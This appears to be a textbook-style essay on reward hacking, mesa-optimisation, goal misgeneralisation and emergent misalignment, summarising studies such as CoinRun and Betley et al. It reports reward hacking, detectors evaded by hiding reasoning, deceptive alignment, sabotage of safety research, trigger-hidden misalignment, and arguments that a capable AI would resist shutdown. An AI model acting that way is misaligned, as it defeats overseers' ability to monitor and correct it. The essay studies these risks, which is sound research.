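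Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. In the earlier example with normal errors, an option that scored 4 on one test had an expected value of 2. If it averages 4 across two tests, its expected value is about 2.7, and with four tests it is 3.2. If every test has the same flaw, adding more does not help. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also suggests choosing an option with one test and then estimating its true value with a second. Researchers do this when they hold back some data for testing. It works until people start choosing by the second test as well.

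Developers can also improve the reward itself. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a short correct answer could outscore a long evasive one only if the bonus for correctness were more than about 2 points on their scale. They also suggest asking for the answer first and giving no reward for length beyond what fits. These changes are sensible, but Sahoo and Shenk didn't test them.

The evidence on detecting reward hacking after it happens is better. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to recognise it in records of AI agents working on computer tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest attempts, the network caught 83 per cent of the hacks. A large language model acting as judge caught 71 per cent under similar conditions, at roughly 10,000 times the cost by their estimate.

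The small network relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without that text, it caught only 9 per cent of the hacks, and a version trained without the text caught 23 per cent. An agent that hid its reasoning could therefore escape notice fairly easily. The hacks also came from agents instructed to cheat, and another model had rewritten their text to remove explicit references to hacking, so the network might do worse on hacks that arise without instructions.

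False alarms are also a problem when cheating is rare. If one attempt in 100 is a hack, then among 10,000 attempts the network would flag about 83 hacks and 495 honest attempts, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. The flags could still save people a lot of work, because they would check 578 attempts instead of 10,000. But if developers used the flags as a penalty in training, they would also reward any hack the network missed.

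## What a trained system comes to pursue

A model that cheats on a test still scores well on it. But a trained system can also competently pursue something other than what its designers rewarded, and lose reward as a result.

This can happen because training adjusts a system based only on its scores, and different goals can produce the same scores. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine rewarding an agent for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red objects do equally well, so the reward does not favour either. But in a maze with a blue door and a red box, the two agents would go to different places.

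### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimised for from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because, although people design it to keep water in a bottle, it doesn't search for ways to do this.

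A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good parameter settings. The network it produces may also be an optimiser, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). Nobody writes the mesa-optimiser's objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. The *inner alignment problem* is getting this objective to match the training objective. The *outer alignment problem* is getting the training objective to match the intended goal, and Goodhart's law mainly concerns this second problem.

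Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour mesa-optimisers, and give a simple model of why. Suppose training has *P* units of optimisation to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs a different policy. A system that does *x* units of searching for itself costs training *f*(*x*) units to build. Each situation then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

units in total. Training has to divide its remaining effort among all the situations, but the system can apply its whole search to whichever one it faces. If *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best choice with two situations is only one unit of search, which barely raises the total, from 500 to 500.5. With 100 situations, it is best to spend everything on search, which raises the total from 10 to about 32.

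The model leaves out how training would find such a system. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, as with the hardest function in Lenski's digital organisms. They also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimiser understands the training objective but satisfies it only as a means to a different objective of its own. In 2019 they considered all this possible in more advanced systems, and said that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

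### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward in common RL training methods mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that people are mistaken to think of an RL agent as trying to maximise reward, as textbooks often describe it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself, but training has never reinforced doing so. If it had come to value clearing up rubbish, it would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

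Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that training a system on an objective doesn't ensure the system will pursue it, and both mention that evolution did not make people pursue genetic fitness. But Hubinger and colleagues treat the training objective as the one the system's own objective should match. Turner thinks designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise, and instead ask which habits of thought a reward will strengthen. His argument also doesn't require the system to perform an internal search. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward, however it makes that choice.

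By 2025 Turner had become less confident that RL would not produce reward optimisers. He had argued that an agent would come to value other things before it learned what reward was. But a language model learns about reward in pretraining, so RL could reinforce thoughts about getting it. He still predicted that ordinary RL would not produce a reward optimiser unless someone set out to make one.

Reward hacking doesn't settle whether a model pursues reward. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests may be pursuing reward, but it may equally have learned to make tests pass. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. Turner's argument is a convincing objection to calling trained agents reward maximisers by definition, but it is much weaker as a prediction about language models, as his own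 revision shows.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents pursue when two goals that coincided in training later require different behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

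They found similar failures in other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in or near the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with objects | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

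Keys are useful only for opening chests, so the third agent had learned to pursue a means for its own sake. It isn't obvious that the agent in the second game made a mistake, because the reward never determined whether colour or shape mattered.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running past coins, so it may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

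Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere. In levels like these, an agent that runs to the end can miss the coin, so the reward distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end. The maze with cheese needed more variation, as the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large area in training.

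"Running to the end" may still be too simple a description of what the CoinRun agent learned. Its network had an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. Although both parts had trained on the same reward, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

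Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent gets little reward and its behaviour looks more like pursuing a goal than following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, one policy reliably went to the goal's old position, and their measure put the probability that it was pursuing a goal at over 99.9 per cent. The probability was about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A network could run to the end of every level by following a few good rules, without searching through plans.

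### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train language models in several stages, each with a different objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how such stages combine, again using agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agents reached first.

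The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, even though nothing in training determined what they should do with two. For each agent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, not counting near ties.

Preferences from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

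Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which training raises the value of the current goal only until the agent pursues it well enough. Suppose this happens when the goal's value reaches 10, and colour and shape share each increase equally. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 5 each. Training on a red cross next adds only 2.5 each to red and cross, because red already contributes 5. The agent ends with 7.5 for red, 5 for diamond and 2.5 for cross. In the opposite order, cross would end with 5 and diamond with 2.5. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black mattered least, probably because the maze walls were black too.

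The model predicted agents' preferences best when it included both stages of training and their order. It did almost as well when it ignored the order, but clearly worse when it used only the last stage. This is a reason to doubt that a final stage of training simply replaces the goals learned before it. However, the agents were small image-processing networks with one or two stages of training and one training run each, and language models may behave quite differently.

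### Broad harm from narrow training

Training can also produce harmful tendencies that nobody was trying to teach. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of similar requests. It also began to give malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology.

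Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On a set of questions chosen to reveal it, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent, but weaker recent models showed almost no effect. These percentages depend heavily on the questions and don't predict how often ordinary users would get such answers.

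One comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with a flaw, for example to teach a class about security. Neither a model trained on these examples nor one trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A careless or malicious assistant would give someone flawed code without telling them, and the model trained to do this seems to have learned some of that character along with the code.

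Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The rate reached 40 per cent in one set of experiments. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so it doesn't depend on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That test was harder to judge because the base model answered everything with code, which can be both insecure and malicious. Most of the training data in these studies came at least partly from other language models, so it is less clear how often people's ordinary mistakes would have the same effect.

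These models learned by imitating examples, but in November 2025 researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that RL with a flawed reward could have a similar result. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it did worse on tests of misalignment. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, although training had never rewarded sabotage.

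When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. As in the comparison where users asked for insecure code, the instruction makes the same behaviour look permitted rather than dishonest. The experiment shows that cheating on real training tasks can lead to wider misalignment, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks where cheating would work.

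The sabotage meets the conditions for a by-product fairly well, but training mostly produced a tendency to use existing abilities in harmful ways. Betley and colleagues also describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not goal-directed, whereas the CoinRun agent consistently ran to the right.

It can be hard to check whether a remedy has worked. In the Anthropic study, further safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved in longer tasks where it used tools. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to format those answers as code. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) warn that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment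 behind such triggers. A model could then pass a test of ordinary questions and still misbehave when a request resembled its training data.

### Whether abilities generalise further than goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the goals its designers intended. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning and good planning from many different tasks. If it has false beliefs about physics, it will make bad predictions whatever its goal, so experience keeps correcting those beliefs. But a system with the wrong goal can still make accurate predictions and plans that work, so nothing comparable corrects the goal.

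Soares adds that good planning can undermine some of what designers have taught a system. Staying switched on helps a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable planner would have a reason to resist a trained habit of letting people shut it down. He therefore expects training that seemed to work on weaker systems to fail when abilities rise sharply.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned two steps in this argument. He asked what the most important differences are between human evolution and building AI, and whether raising a child might also count as an example of developing an intelligence. He also asked why a system would learn to pursue goals single-mindedly before, or at about the same time as, it becomes superhuman at science. Both skills may have a simple logical structure, but that doesn't determine the order in which systems acquire them. He compared this to matter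 and energy, which are equivalent, even though people can harness vast amounts of energy without being able to turn it into useful amounts of matter.

The contrary view is that intended goals may generalise further than abilities. Language models learn a great deal about human norms from text, and judging whether an action is acceptable is often easier than carrying it out. For example, a model may know that it shouldn't poison a rival long before it knows how to. Turner wrote in 2025 that alignment looked much easier than he had thought in mid-2022, and he was especially grateful that training a language model to follow instructions generalises so far. Steven Byrnes sets out both positions in *Sharp Left Turn discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic. He attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous future systems will be and how much people will supervise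 them.

CoinRun shows part of the asymmetry that Soares describes. An agent lost reward for running into an obstacle wherever the coin was, but it lost nothing for having the wrong goal until the coin moved. However, the agent had no way of knowing that people wanted the coin, and training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere largely corrected its goal. Training can evidently correct a goal as well as an ability if it includes situations where the wrong goal scores worse. Soares could reply that developers may not know which situations those are, and that a powerful system might prevent the correction.

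Emergent misalignment is harder to fit into either view. Training on dishonest code affected models' answers about unrelated subjects, so norms do generalise in language models. If a little bad training can spread that far, good training may too. The effect was stronger in more capable models, which could mean that greater ability makes both good and bad training more influential. But the researchers changed the models' behaviour by training them on bad examples, so this was not a case of ability suddenly increasing while existing goals failed to keep up.

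None of these experiments tests what happens to a system's goals when its abilities rise sharply, which is the case that worries Soares most. A modest start would be to train agents of increasing ability on CoinRun, moving the coin from its usual place in the same small share of levels for each agent, and see whether stronger agents were more or less likely to pursue the coin.
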